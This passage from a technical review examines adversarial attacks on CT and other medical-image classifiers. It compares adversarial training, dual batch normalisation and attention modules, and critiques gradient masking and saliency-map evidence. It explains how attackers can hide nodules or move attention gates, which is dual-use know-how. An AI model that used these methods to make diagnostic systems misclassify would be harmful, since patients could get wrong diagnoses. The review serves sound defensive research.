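Li and Liu (2023), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning*, reported that FGSM cut a classifier's accuracy on non-COVID images from 80% to 0%. They adapted a ResNet-50 to 349 COVID-19 images and 397 other CT images, all taken from preprints. Its overall accuracy was 76.3%. They then attacked the 40 non-COVID test images at a range of budgets:

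| ε | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 75% | 47.5% | 17.5% | 0% |

Accuracy reached zero only at ε = 0.9. If pixels were scaled from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn a black pixel almost white. If the attack was applied after standardising with ImageNet's statistics, 0.9 is still a change of about 52 grey levels out of 255. Li and Liu say that a person could recognise the altered images at ε = 0.3, where the network still classified 30 of the 40 images correctly. An undefended network should fail at a much smaller ε, so the attack probably didn't work properly.

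The paper is also poor evidence about defences. Li and Liu describe how a developer could attack the model, add the altered images to the training data and retrain, but they give no accuracy for a retrained model and acknowledge that they only discuss defences without testing them extensively.

### Organs, with the strongest test

Mouton and colleagues provide the best evidence that adversarial training can work on CT. Besides their experiments with relabelled images, they adversarially trained a network on each of their five data sets. The CT set, OrganSMNIST, consists of small slices labelled by organ. They used TRADES with β = 5, ten steps of PGD and a budget of 4/255, averaged the weights, and stopped training according to accuracy on attacked validation images. They chose the other settings on validation data as well, and then ran AutoAttack at 4/255:

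| Images | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CT organs | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |
| Retinal OCT | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Tissue under a microscope | 76.1% | 57.5% |

The undefended CT network scored about zero under the same attack, so the defence accounts for most of the 67.9%. CT also had the smallest difference between clean and attacked accuracy, at 5.8 points, possibly because a network can recognise an organ from its overall shape, which faint pixel changes don't alter much. A small nodule or a faint bleed gives a classifier less to rely on.

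The main reason for caution is the size of the images. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels, a forty-ninth as many as a 224 × 224 slice, so in the linear example from earlier, the same ε would move the score only a forty-ninth as far. The effect of an attack on a deep network isn't strictly proportional to the number of pixels, and the undefended network failed completely even at 32 × 32, but a developer shouldn't expect 67.9% on full-size slices. Mouton and colleagues say that higher resolutions and 3D images still need testing.

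### Plastic inserts and a suspiciously weak attack

A model observer is software that assesses the quality of CT images by performing a task on them, such as finding a faint object. Physicists can use one to find how far they can lower the radiation dose before objects become too hard to see. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked and then defended a neural-network model observer in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*.

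The network had learned from 30,000 images of a phantom, a plastic block that stands in for a patient. Some images contained a cylinder 3 to 7 mm wide, and others had none. Human observers had rated from 0 to 3 how sure they were that they could see a cylinder, and had marked its position. The network predicted both the rating and the position. Balli and colleagues tested it by five-fold cross-validation and kept closely related images in the same fold, which should limit leakage.

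The attacks were FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the network's answer. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 52.3% of images before adversarial training and 7.3% after training on images designed to change the rating. When the training also included images designed to change the position, the attack's success rate on ratings was 12.5%.

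The attack should have succeeded far more often than 52.3% of the time on the undefended network, before the defense cut its success rate to 7.3%. It has no fixed budget, so it can keep enlarging the change to an image until the classifier's answer flips, and it normally succeeds on nearly every image. FGSM, a much cruder attack, reached about 75% at some budgets, and a cruder attack beating a stronger one is one of the usual signs of gradient masking.

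A likely cause is that the network produces one number between 0 and 1, which software converts into the four ratings. The Carlini–Wagner attack needs a score for each class, and the converted scores may give it poor gradients. This problem could also explain part of the 7.3%. Applying PGD directly to the network's output would be a better test. The errors are also milder than a missed cancer, since changing a rating from 2 to 3 counts as a successful attack.

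### Noise that a scanner could produce

A pixel budget allows patterns that no scanner would create. In *On the robustness of deep learning-based lung-nodule classification for CT images*, Shen, Tsai and colleagues (2020) restricted the attacker to realistic noise. They matched the graininess of real scanner noise by using a noise power spectrum, which describes how strong the noise is at each level of fineness. They set the noise strength to match a scan at 100 mAs (milliampere-seconds, tube current times exposure time).

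The network classified 3D images of nodules as benign or malignant, and agreed well with radiologists' ratings (an area under the ROC curve, or AUC, of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Random noise changed its answer at least once for 17.4% of the test images, so noise from a scanner could change some diagnoses without an attacker. When an optimiser searched for the most harmful noise of the same kind, the figure rose to 34.3%.

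Shen and colleagues then collected the noise patterns that had changed the network's answers, fine-tuned the network on them and repeated the process. After two rounds, the share of images affected by harmful noise had fallen from 23.4% to 10.8% in the training set and from 34.3% to 21.1% in the test set. The smaller relative improvement on test images suggests that the network partly memorised the noise it had seen. After retraining, optimised noise still changed more test answers than random noise had changed before retraining.

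### Fresh examples or stored ones

Making the adversarial images once and storing them takes much less computation than attacking the current network at every step, but results on CT scans are mixed. Balli and colleagues attacked the network, retrained it on the resulting images and attacked it again, and saw no gain in robustness. Robustness improved only when they computed new examples during training. Shen and colleagues worked in rounds and did see a gain. Realistic scanner noise is far more limited than arbitrary pixel changes, so a few rounds may cover more of the possible attacks.

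*No Surprises* (Liu, Setio and colleagues, 2020) is the largest CT study of stored examples. It used 6,488 chest scans to train a nodule detector. The detector first marks many possible nodules, then a second network examines a 64 × 64 × 64 voxel cube around each one and rejects the false alarms. The researchers used PGD to attack this second network in three ways: they hid real nodules, made healthy tissue or pure noise look like a nodule, and adjusted a nodule generator until it produced realistic nodules that the network missed. They then fine-tuned the network on the resulting examples.

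Attacks lowered the original network's average confidence in real nodules from 0.86 to 0.25, while the network trained on adversarial noise averaged 0.91 under attack. On attacked patches without nodules, where a low score is correct, adversarial training lowered the average from 0.82 to 0.26. Both are large improvements, but Liu and colleagues computed the training examples and the test attacks on the same original network. The retrained network therefore faced a transfer attack very similar to its training data. An attacker with the new weights would compute noise for the retrained network, and this experiment doesn't show how well the network would resist that noise.

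Training on ordinary Poisson noise also helped against these attacks, which suggests that they were fairly easy to resist. It raised the confidence in attacked nodules from 0.25 to 0.78 and reduced the score on attacked healthy tissue to 0.18, lower than training on adversarial noise did.

### The price on clean scans

Mouton and colleagues use "useful nonrobust features" to mean faint patterns that carry information about the class but that an attacker can easily flip. Adversarial training makes the network rely on them less, which lowers its accuracy on clean scans.

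Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean balanced accuracy by about 2 to 12 points across the five data sets. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on the microscope images and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal OCT. Raising the perturbation budget in training to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy slightly more on every set, because fewer features remain useful under a larger attack.

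Whether the price is worth paying depends partly on how often attacks happen. Suppose an undefended classifier gets every attacked scan wrong, while a defended one gets 67.9% of them right but is d points less accurate on clean scans. The defended classifier makes fewer mistakes overall only if the share of scans under attack is greater than

d / (d + 67.9)

This is 3% of scans if d is 2, 7% if d is 5 and 15% if d is 12. Few hospitals would expect that many attacks. But the calculation gives all errors equal weight, while an attacker picks the scans where a wrong answer does the most damage or pays the most. Adversarial training therefore makes more sense for a classifier used to approve insurance claims or measure drug trial outcomes than for one that a hospital uses only on its own scans.

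Two of the CT studies found no significant drop in detection performance. Balli and colleagues saw no significant change in how well their network found the inserts. Liu and colleagues saw a small improvement in average sensitivity across seven false-alarm rates, from one per eight scans to eight per scan. Adding adversarial noise raised the average from 88.9% to 90.1% on 174 scans from their own collection, and from 83.6% to 85.6% on 272 NLST scans. The intervals around the scores before and after overlap almost completely. For the NLST scans, they run from 74% to 92% before and from 77% to 93% after.

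These results don't show that a network can become robust without losing clean accuracy. Half the training signal for ratings in Balli and colleagues' network came from clean images, and finding a cylinder in uniform plastic is a simple task. Liu and colleagues mixed stored adversarial patches with real ones, which is a mild form of adversarial training. Neither team showed that its network withstands strong white-box PGD. The only network in these CT studies that withstood AutoAttack came from a set of experiments in which every robust network lost clean accuracy.

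### Dual batch normalisation

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, tried to avoid the loss by changing the network's normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, which many convolutional networks use, keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale. For each channel (one of the maps that a layer produces), it computes

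output = γ · (h − μ) / √(σ² + c) + b

Here h is the incoming value, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that channel over the current batch, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift b. After training, it uses stored averages of μ and σ² instead of computing them from each batch.

Adversarial images can produce different averages from clean ones. Suppose a channel has a mean of 1.0 on clean slices and 1.6 on attacked slices. If a batch contains equal numbers of both, the shared mean is 1.3, so the clean values end up centred below zero and the attacked values above it. Later layers then have to cope with both. Dual batch normalisation keeps two sets of μ, σ², γ and b, one for each kind of image, while both kinds share all the filters. Each training step adds the two losses together:

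L(clean slices, clean normalisation) + L(attacked slices, adversarial normalisation)

Han and colleagues tested adversarial training on 6,691 patches from LUNA16, a set of 888 lung CT scans, and on knee MRI and chest X-rays. They used ResNet-50 and ten steps of PGD with ε = 0.005, or about 1.3/255. On CT, ordinary adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC on clean images. With dual normalisation, that AUC did not differ significantly from that of a network without adversarial training.

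The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001, and the CT test set had only about 670 patches, so they could easily have missed a modest loss. They also split the patches at random. With an average of 7.5 patches per scan and 80% of all patches in the training set, nearly every test patch would have come from a scan that also had patches in the training set.

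A more serious problem is that a hospital must choose which normalisation set to use without knowing whether a scan has been altered. Han and colleagues found that the loss surface changed dramatically when they switched between the clean and adversarial sets, and that the clean set avoided the smoothing that adversarial training produces. That smoothing is a large part of what makes a network hard to attack. If the hospital always uses the clean set, an attacker can compute gradients through it and may fool the classifier easily. If it always uses the adversarial set, it may lose the clean accuracy that the method was meant to preserve.

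A fair test would use one normalisation set for every image and report both clean accuracy and accuracy under a white-box attack with that same set in use. Han and colleagues present attack results only for chest X-rays, so their CT experiment shows that dual normalisation can protect clean accuracy, but not that it leaves a CT classifier robust.

### How much depends on the budget

Adversarial training protects a network up to roughly the budget it trained on, and the protection fades beyond that. In the phantom study, FGSM almost never succeeded against the trained network at budgets up to about 0.01, but it succeeded on about 60% of images at 0.1. At 0.2 and above, the trained and untrained networks behaved much alike, because the changes had badly damaged the images.

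The CT studies used such different budgets and measures that nobody can rank their methods by comparing the results:

| Study | Task | Test | Before training | After training | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joel and colleagues | Malignant nodules | PGD, ε = 0.002 on pixels scaled to unit variance | 26.9% accuracy | 67.7% accuracy | Tiny budget; attack may correct errors |
| Paul and colleagues | Malignant nodules | FGSM | 39–46% accuracy | 82.3% accuracy | Weak attack; ensemble added at the same time |
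| Li and Liu | COVID-19 | FGSM, ε = 0.9 | 0% accuracy | No result | Visible changes; defence untested |
| Shen and colleagues | Malignant nodules | Optimised noise at 100 mAs | 34.3% of answers changed | 21.1% of answers changed | Covers only realistic noise |
| Liu and colleagues | Nodule detection | PGD computed on the original network | 0.25 confidence in nodules | 0.91 confidence in nodules | Transfer attack only |
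| Mouton and colleagues | Organs | AutoAttack, 4/255 | About 0% accuracy | 67.9% accuracy | 32 × 32 images |
| Balli and colleagues | Inserts in a phantom | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 52.3% of attacks succeeded | 7.3% of attacks succeeded | Attack weak even before training |

None of these studies trained a 3D diagnostic classifier on PGD examples recomputed at every step or tested a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks). Han and colleagues, who used 2D images, expected adversarial training to be harder with higher-dimensional inputs. Developers working with full CT volumes will have to measure the benefits and drawbacks themselves.

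### Whether the training helps when nobody attacks

Adversarial training could be worthwhile even where attacks are unlikely if it also helped a classifier cope with poor scans or unfamiliar scanners. Mouton and colleagues tested this with MedMNIST-C, which adds noise, blur, contrast changes and compression damage to their five test sets. The adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary ones on every set except the chest X-rays, with average accuracy 8 to 33 percentage points higher. On retinal OCT, for example, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 60.9%.

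The ordinary networks had not trained on these kinds of damage, so the comparison favors adversarial training. Adding blurred and noisy images to the training set might bring much of the same benefit without the roughly tenfold increase in training computation that ten-step PGD required. In nodule detection, too, ordinary Poisson noise raised Liu and colleagues' scores to 92.0% and 86.3%, slightly more than adversarial noise did. Realistic nodules chosen by PGD raised them to 91.2% and 87.9%, so searching for difficult anatomy may be more useful than searching for difficult noise.

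Training on adversarial noise did have one advantage in that study. When Liu and colleagues added strong Poisson noise to real nodules, the original network's average confidence fell to 0.78. The average was 0.80 for the network trained on Poisson noise and 0.91 for the one trained on adversarial noise. Low-dose scans are noisy, so this could matter in lung screening, but the experiment measured confidence, not how many nodules the networks found.

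Scans from another hospital are a harder test than artificial damage, and the evidence on them comes only from X-rays. Han and colleagues trained on one large collection and tested on 22,433 X-rays from another institution. The network with dual normalisation did about as well as the ordinary one overall, and slightly worse on an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues reported better results under changes of contrast on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound, but their method also trains on altered contrast, so the improvement may not come from the adversarial training. Developers who want a CT classifier to work on other scanners should test it on scans from those scanners, whether or not it has had adversarial training.

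Adversarial training may also make a network's answers easier to check. A saliency map colours each pixel by how strongly it affects the loss or the class score. Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate how well such maps pointed to the disease, from 0 (useless) to 5 (clear and unambiguous), using 100 images of each type. On CT, the maps averaged 0.47 for the ordinary network, 2.32 for the adversarially trained network and 2.50 for the network with dual normalisation. When one radiologist rated X-ray maps, training on random noise improved them less than adversarial training did, so the effect doesn't come merely from training on more varied images. Even so, a score of 2 means a doubtful match, and Han and colleagues left open whether the maps would help radiologists make better diagnoses.

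## What attention modules do and why they might resist attacks

Unlike adversarial training, which changes how a network learns, an attention module changes the network's architecture. Researchers originally added these modules to improve accuracy on clean images. Some now propose them as a defence, because a module that weakens irrelevant features might also weaken an attacker's changes to those features. Whether it does depends on how the module calculates the weights it applies to features.

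### The SE block

A convolutional layer produces C channels, each a map of H × W numbers. The squeeze-and-excitation (SE) block comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*. It multiplies each channel u_c by a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

Pool: z_c = average of u_c over all positions (C × H × W becomes C)

Gate: s = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁z)) (C becomes C/r, then C again)

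Rescale: ũ_c = s_c · u_c (C × H × W)

Here ReLU replaces negative values with zero, σ is the sigmoid, and the reduction ratio r sets the size of the middle layer. For a 256 × 56 × 56 feature map and r = 16, pooling gives 256 averages, W₁ reduces them to 16 numbers, and W₂ expands these into 256 gates. The two matrices have 2C²/r = 8,192 weights in total.

A ResNet is a stack of blocks that each compute x + F(x), where F is a few convolutions and the "+ x" is called a skip connection. The SE block usually goes at the end of F, before the addition. In ResNet-50, SE blocks add about 2.5 million parameters to the original 25 million, mostly in the last stage, which has 2,048 channels. Hu and colleagues found that many gates in that stage were close to 1, so the SE blocks there did little and removing them barely affected accuracy. A smaller variant, which *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation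 Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) also uses, replaces the two matrices with a short filter that slides along the list of channel averages and needs only five weights for 256 channels.

### CBAM

The convolutional block attention module (CBAM) weights channels first and positions second. Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, defined it as follows, where F is now the feature map and MLP stands for the same two small layers as in the SE block:

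M_c = σ( MLP(average of each channel) + MLP(maximum of each channel) ) (C × 1 × 1)

F′ = M_c · F (C × H × W)

M_s = σ( 7 × 7 convolution of [average over channels, maximum over channels] ) (1 × H × W)

F″ = M_s · F′ (C × H × W)

The convolution that produces the spatial map M_s has 2 × 7 × 7 = 98 weights, so CBAM adds barely more parameters to ResNet-50 than SE does. In a 3D network, a 7 × 7 × 7 filter would need 686 weights, but the channel gates would need no more than in 2D.

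Woo and colleagues also put the module at the end of F. The classifier in *Classification based deep learning models for lung cancer and disease* (2025) instead applies CBAM after adding the skip connection, and this placement affects how the classifier responds to an attack.

### Self-attention

A vision transformer uses self-attention in place of most convolutions. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches and turned each patch into a token, a vector of 768 numbers in their smallest model. A 224 × 224 slice gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network adds information about each patch's position and one extra token for the final classification, so the input X to each layer is 197 × 768.

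A self-attention layer multiplies X by three learned matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V. It usually does this in several parallel heads, here 12, each with 64 numbers per token:

A = softmax( QKᵀ / √64 ) (197 × 197)

output = AV (197 × 64)

Each row of A contains the weights used to combine all the tokens' values into one token's output. The softmax makes each row add up to 1, so a larger weight on one token means smaller weights on others. SE gates can all be high at once because they don't have to add up to 1. A fourth matrix combines the heads, which brings the total to 4 × 768² ≈ 2.4 million learned weights per layer. The 12 layers of the smallest model have about 28 million of these weights, out of 86 million parameters.

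A developer can also add self-attention to a convolutional CT classifier. The last feature map of ResNet-50 is 2,048 × 7 × 7, which gives 49 tokens of 2,048 numbers each. Reducing each token to 768 numbers and applying one self-attention layer adds about 3.9 million weights. This may suit small CT collections better than a full transformer, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers needed very large training sets to beat ResNets.

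### Two channels under attack

Suppose an SE block has two channels. The first responds to a nodule and has a gate of 0.9, and the second responds to healthy-looking background and has a gate of 0.1. Both have a value of 2.0, and the score for disease is the first output minus the second:

0.9 × 2.0 − 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.60

An attacker who wants to hide the nodule lowers the first channel by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2. If the gates stay fixed, the first output falls by 0.18 and the second rises by only 0.02:

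0.9 × 1.8 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.40

The score drops by 0.20. Without the gates, the same changes would have lowered it by 0.40, so the module halves the drop, almost entirely by suppressing the change to the background channel.

The next layer can undo this protection. If it multiplies the second channel by 10, the change of 0.02 becomes 0.20 again. A gate also shrinks the useful signal in a channel by the same factor as the perturbation, so it helps only if the channel carried little useful information.

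### Why attention might help

Woo and colleagues suggested that CBAM improves accuracy partly by reducing noise from clutter. *An Effective Fusion Method to Enhance the Robustness of CNN* (2022) describes a defence that uses the same idea, strengthening informative regions and minimising background noise. In *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2021), Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues tested whether emphasising important features makes a network robust and got mixed results.

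A perfect spatial map would protect a classifier very well. If the map had a weight of 1 on a lung nodule and 0 everywhere else, and the attacker couldn't change it, the attacker would have to alter the nodule itself. The nodule in the earlier example is 690 HU brighter than the surrounding lung. With a budget of 4/255 in the lung window (23.5 HU), the attacker could cancel only 23.5/690, or about 3%, of the evidence if the score depended equally on all the nodule's pixels.

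Faint lesions would get less protection. Clotted blood and grey matter differ by only 25 HU, and the same attack budget could cancel 5% of that difference in a brain window but 25% in a 400 HU window.

In practice, spatial attention maps are coarse. In the last stage of ResNet-50, each of the 49 positions covers 32 × 32 pixels, or about 50 mm across if the slice is 350 mm wide. A high weight on a nodule therefore also lets through changes to a large area of lung around it. An SE block can't suppress a specific region, because it applies the same gate to a channel at every position.

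Suppressing channels may also help resist attacks. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *CIFS* that attacks on photographs strongly activate channels that count against the correct class, and that adversarial training only partly prevents this. Their module makes a provisional prediction partway through the network and calculates how each channel affects the scores of the two most likely classes. It then turns down the channels that lower those scores. Using two classes makes it more likely that the correct one is included when the attack has already changed the top prediction.

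### Why it might not

**The attacker can move the gates.** A module computes its gates from the attacked image, and every step has a gradient. A small change to a gated channel has two parts:

change in s · u ≈ s · (change in u) + u · (change in s)

The two-channel example included only the first part. Suppose the attack also shifts the input to each sigmoid by 1, in whichever direction helps the attacker. The gate of 0.9 falls to 0.768 and the gate of 0.1 rises to 0.232:

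0.768 × 1.8 − 0.232 × 2.2 ≈ 0.87

The score has now fallen by 0.73, nearly twice as much as with no gates. The learned weights determine whether an attacker can shift the sigmoid inputs that far within the perturbation budget.

CT makes this problem worse for SE blocks. On a 56 × 56 feature map, a 10 mm nodule covers about two of the 3,136 positions, so the average that sets each gate comes almost entirely from the rest of the slice. An attacker can therefore weaken the nodule's channel by changing pixels far from the nodule. CBAM also uses each channel's maximum, which a strong response at one position can set.

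In self-attention, an attacker can draw weight towards one token. If all 197 tokens have equal scores before the softmax, each gets a weight of about 0.5%. Raising one score by 5 increases that token's weight to 43% and lowers the others. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) designed attacks that do this with a small patch, and in the worst case reduced a vision transformer's accuracy on photographs to zero. However, their patch could contain any pixel values, so it was much more visible than a change of 4/255.

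**The perturbation can bypass the module.** When an SE block or CBAM sits at the end of the residual branch F, the ResNet block computes x + s · F(x), where s is the module's gate. Any perturbation already in x passes through the skip connection at full strength, even if s is zero. The lung-disease classifier prevents this by applying the module after the addition.

Narrow attention could make a classifier more vulnerable to L2 attacks, unless the lesion's signal is much stronger in the smaller set of pixels. An L2 attack of size ε can shift an average of k pixels by at most ε/√k, so it can shift a score that averages 32 pixels ten times as far as one that averages 3,200. An L∞ attack of size ε can shift either score by at most ε.

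Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* that plain SE blocks made adversarially trained networks less robust on small photographs. They suspect that the blocks suppress or amplify some channels too much. They added another skip connection around the SE block, which in effect multiplies each channel by 1 + s instead of s. Gates of 0.9 and 0.1 then become 1.9 and 1.1, which are much closer in proportion, and they report that robustness improved. This counts against the idea that strong suppression protects a network. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, instead attribute the problem to the reduction ratio r, because SE blocks with r = 4 helped in their tests on larger photographs.

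**Saturated gates can hide gradients.** A sigmoid gate very close to 0 or 1 has almost no slope. Part of the resulting stability is real. *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (2021) explains that a saturated sigmoid needs a larger change in its input to change its output. For example, raising the sigmoid's input by 1 raises a gate of 0.001 only to 0.0027. But a larger shift may still be possible, and an attack that follows the gradient may never find it.

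A defence without attention modules shows how misleading a failed gradient attack can be. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained networks to keep their internal values saturated, and gradient attacks mostly failed. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in a *Comment* on that paper, built a similar network that kept 96.6% accuracy under FGSM. They then made the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient and used the resulting images to attack the original network, which reduced its accuracy to 1.7%.

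An attention module is less likely to stop PGD completely, because gradients still flow through the features it multiplies. But PGD may work as if the gates were fixed, and so fail to find attacks that do damage by changing them. Lovisotto and colleagues found this in vision transformers, where the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. They therefore aimed their attack at the scores before the softmax.

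### Why a tidy heat map proves little

Papers on attention often show a heat map centred on the lesion and treat it as a sign of robustness. Some maps show the module's own spatial weights, while others come from Grad-CAM, which multiplies each channel of a late feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds the results and keeps only the positive values. Woo and colleagues based their suggestion about noise reduction partly on Grad-CAM maps.

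Both kinds of map describe an image before an attack, but robustness depends on how much an attack can change the classifier's score. Changing pixels where a map has low values can still affect the score, because each feature in the network's late layers depends on a wide area of the slice. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) notes that adversarial perturbations often lie outside the regions that Grad-CAM highlights.

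A Grad-CAM map can also look correct when the classifier's prediction is wrong. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), an attacked network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner" for a picture of a dog and a cat. Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still marked the right animals. The paper presents this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust, even though the attack had fooled the classifier. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) presents an adversarial patch that both changes the prediction and keeps Grad-CAM from highlighting the patch.

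The maps also depend on the method used to make them. *Eigen-CAM* (2020) reports that its maps stayed almost identical when an attack changed the prediction, while Grad-CAM's maps changed. Eigen-CAM ignores the final classification layers, so a stable map doesn't indicate whether the diagnosis is stable. In the lung nodule studies covered by the review *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a variant called Grad-CAM++ had a 73% overlap with radiologists' markings, compared with 41% for standard Grad-CAM. *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019) shows that someone who controls the network can alter it so that its maps change greatly while its predictions barely change.

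Robust networks tend to produce more meaningful maps, and Han and colleagues found this on CT. But they first made the networks robust through adversarial training, and the maps improved as a result, so this doesn't mean that a network with good maps is robust.

### What each argument predicts

These arguments lead to different predictions about matched networks with and without an attention module. One useful experiment is to run the network on the clean slice, store the gate values, and reuse them when running it on the attacked slice. If accuracy recovers, the attack was working mainly through the gates.

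| If this is true | Experiments should find |
|---|---|
| Attention suppresses irrelevant changes | The module raises accuracy even under attacks aimed at the gates, and changes outside the lesion do little damage |
| Attackers can move the gates | Stored gates restore much of the lost accuracy, and attacks aimed at the gates do more damage than ordinary PGD |
| Perturbations go around the module | Stored gates make little difference, but moving the module after the skip connection helps |
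| Attention relies on too few features | The network with the module does worse, especially under L2 attacks or attacks confined to the lesion |
| Saturated gates hide gradients | The module seems to help under FGSM or PGD, but the benefit disappears under Square Attack, transfer attacks or PGD with gentler sigmoids |

Adversarial training could change the outcome, because it trains both the filters and the matrices that produce the gates. If PGD can raise the loss by moving a gate, training will tend to make that gate harder to move. A module that doesn't make an ordinary network more robust could therefore help an adversarially trained one. But if saturation keeps PGD from finding attacks through the gates, the network won't be trained against those attacks.

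## Attention modules without adversarial training

No published study appears to have added an attention module to a CT classifier, left the training otherwise unchanged and attacked the resulting model directly. The closest CT study, *Toward Robust Diagnosis* (2022), used a vision transformer to recognise COVID-19, but its method also builds knowledge of the lung cavity into training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Three experiments on other types of images come closer to isolating that effect, one using small photographs and the other two using skin images, retinal images and chest X-rays.

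### CBAM on small photographs

Agrawal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with and without CBAM on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They attacked both networks with FGSM at budgets from 0.05 to 0.3, and with PGD at a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.01. These are the accuracies:

| Images | Network | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
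|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 83.0% | 13.6% | 0.02% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | With CBAM | 80.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain | 89.9% | 42.4% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | With CBAM | 92.7% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 77.2% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | With CBAM | 75.7% | 19.3% | 12.6% | 2.8% |

Under FGSM, CBAM made the network much easier to fool on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and slightly harder to fool on CIFAR-100. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that attention helps when there are many classes. If so, it would do little for CT classifiers, which often have only two or three. But one dataset with 100 classes isn't enough to establish this, especially since CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. The paper also gives only one result per network and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

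Five PGD steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by at most 0.05, a quarter of the stated budget of 0.2. Even 20 steps reach the full budget only at pixels where every step goes in the same direction. If PGD started from the unaltered image, the five-step attack could change each pixel by as much as FGSM at 0.05, so the two columns are directly comparable. The plain network's 13.6% under FGSM on CIFAR-10 falls to 0.02% under PGD, and its 42.4% on Fashion-MNIST falls to 4.3%. Most of its apparent advantage on these two datasets therefore came from the weakness of FGSM.

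The smallest budget the study tested, 0.05, is about 13 grey levels out of 255 if the pixels run from 0 to 1, which is more than the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10. The study could therefore have missed a difference between the networks at smaller budgets where both still work. The larger FGSM budgets are even less informative. On CIFAR-10, the CBAM network's accuracy rose from 0.4% at 0.05 to 6.9% at 0.3, even though a larger budget also allows every smaller change. FGSM's single large step overshoots the most damaging images, so accuracy moves back towards the 10% expected from guessing.

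CIFAR-100 is the only set on which CBAM seems to help under PGD. However, the network's accuracy was still falling, from 12.6% after five steps to 6.6% after ten and 2.8% after 20. There is also reason to doubt that the direct attack worked properly. Agrawal and colleagues transferred attacks between the two networks and from VGG-16, and at ε = 0.05 FGSM left these accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| FGSM computed on | Plain ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with CBAM |
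|---|---|---|
| The network under attack | 13.4% | 19.3% |
| The other ResNet-50 | 21.3% | 18.3% |
| VGG-16 | 16.2% | 15.7% |

The direct attack does the most damage to the plain network, as expected, but the least to the CBAM network, which is a sign of gradient masking. The same problem appears in milder form under PGD. After five steps, the plain network had 0.2% accuracy under direct PGD and 21.1% under PGD computed on the CBAM network. The CBAM network had 12.6% under direct PGD and 15.4% under PGD computed on the plain network, so using its own gradients helped the attacker surprisingly little. Saturated gates could be causing the masking.

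The VGG-16 attacks give the fairest comparison of these transfer tests because their gradients came from neither ResNet-50, with or without CBAM. On CIFAR-100, CBAM made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 28.3% without it and 28.5% with it after five-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, the network with CBAM was more accurate after five steps (24.2% against 16.4%), but the gap was less than one percentage point after 20 steps.

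### Soft attention on medical images

Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a soft attention block near the end of two networks, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2. The block concatenates an attention-weighted 7 × 7 feature map with an unweighted copy of its input, so a perturbation can reach the final layer without passing through the attention weights. Wasserman trained each network with and without the block on three tasks, including detecting pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on X-rays. He then attacked all twelve versions with L∞ PGD at increasing budgets.

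| Task | Effect of attention in ResNet-50 | Effect of attention in InceptionResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Clearly more robust | About the same |
| Diabetic eye disease | More robust at budgets above 0.02 | About the same |
| Pneumothorax | 1 to 2 points less accurate until both networks reached 80.5% | Clearly less robust |

The results are more mixed than the abstract's description of attention as "a reliable and effective strategy for increasing robust accuracy without sacrifice". Attention helped in two of the six comparisons and clearly hurt in one. It also lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 90.5% to 88.0% on skin images and from 83.2% to 81.8% on retinal images.

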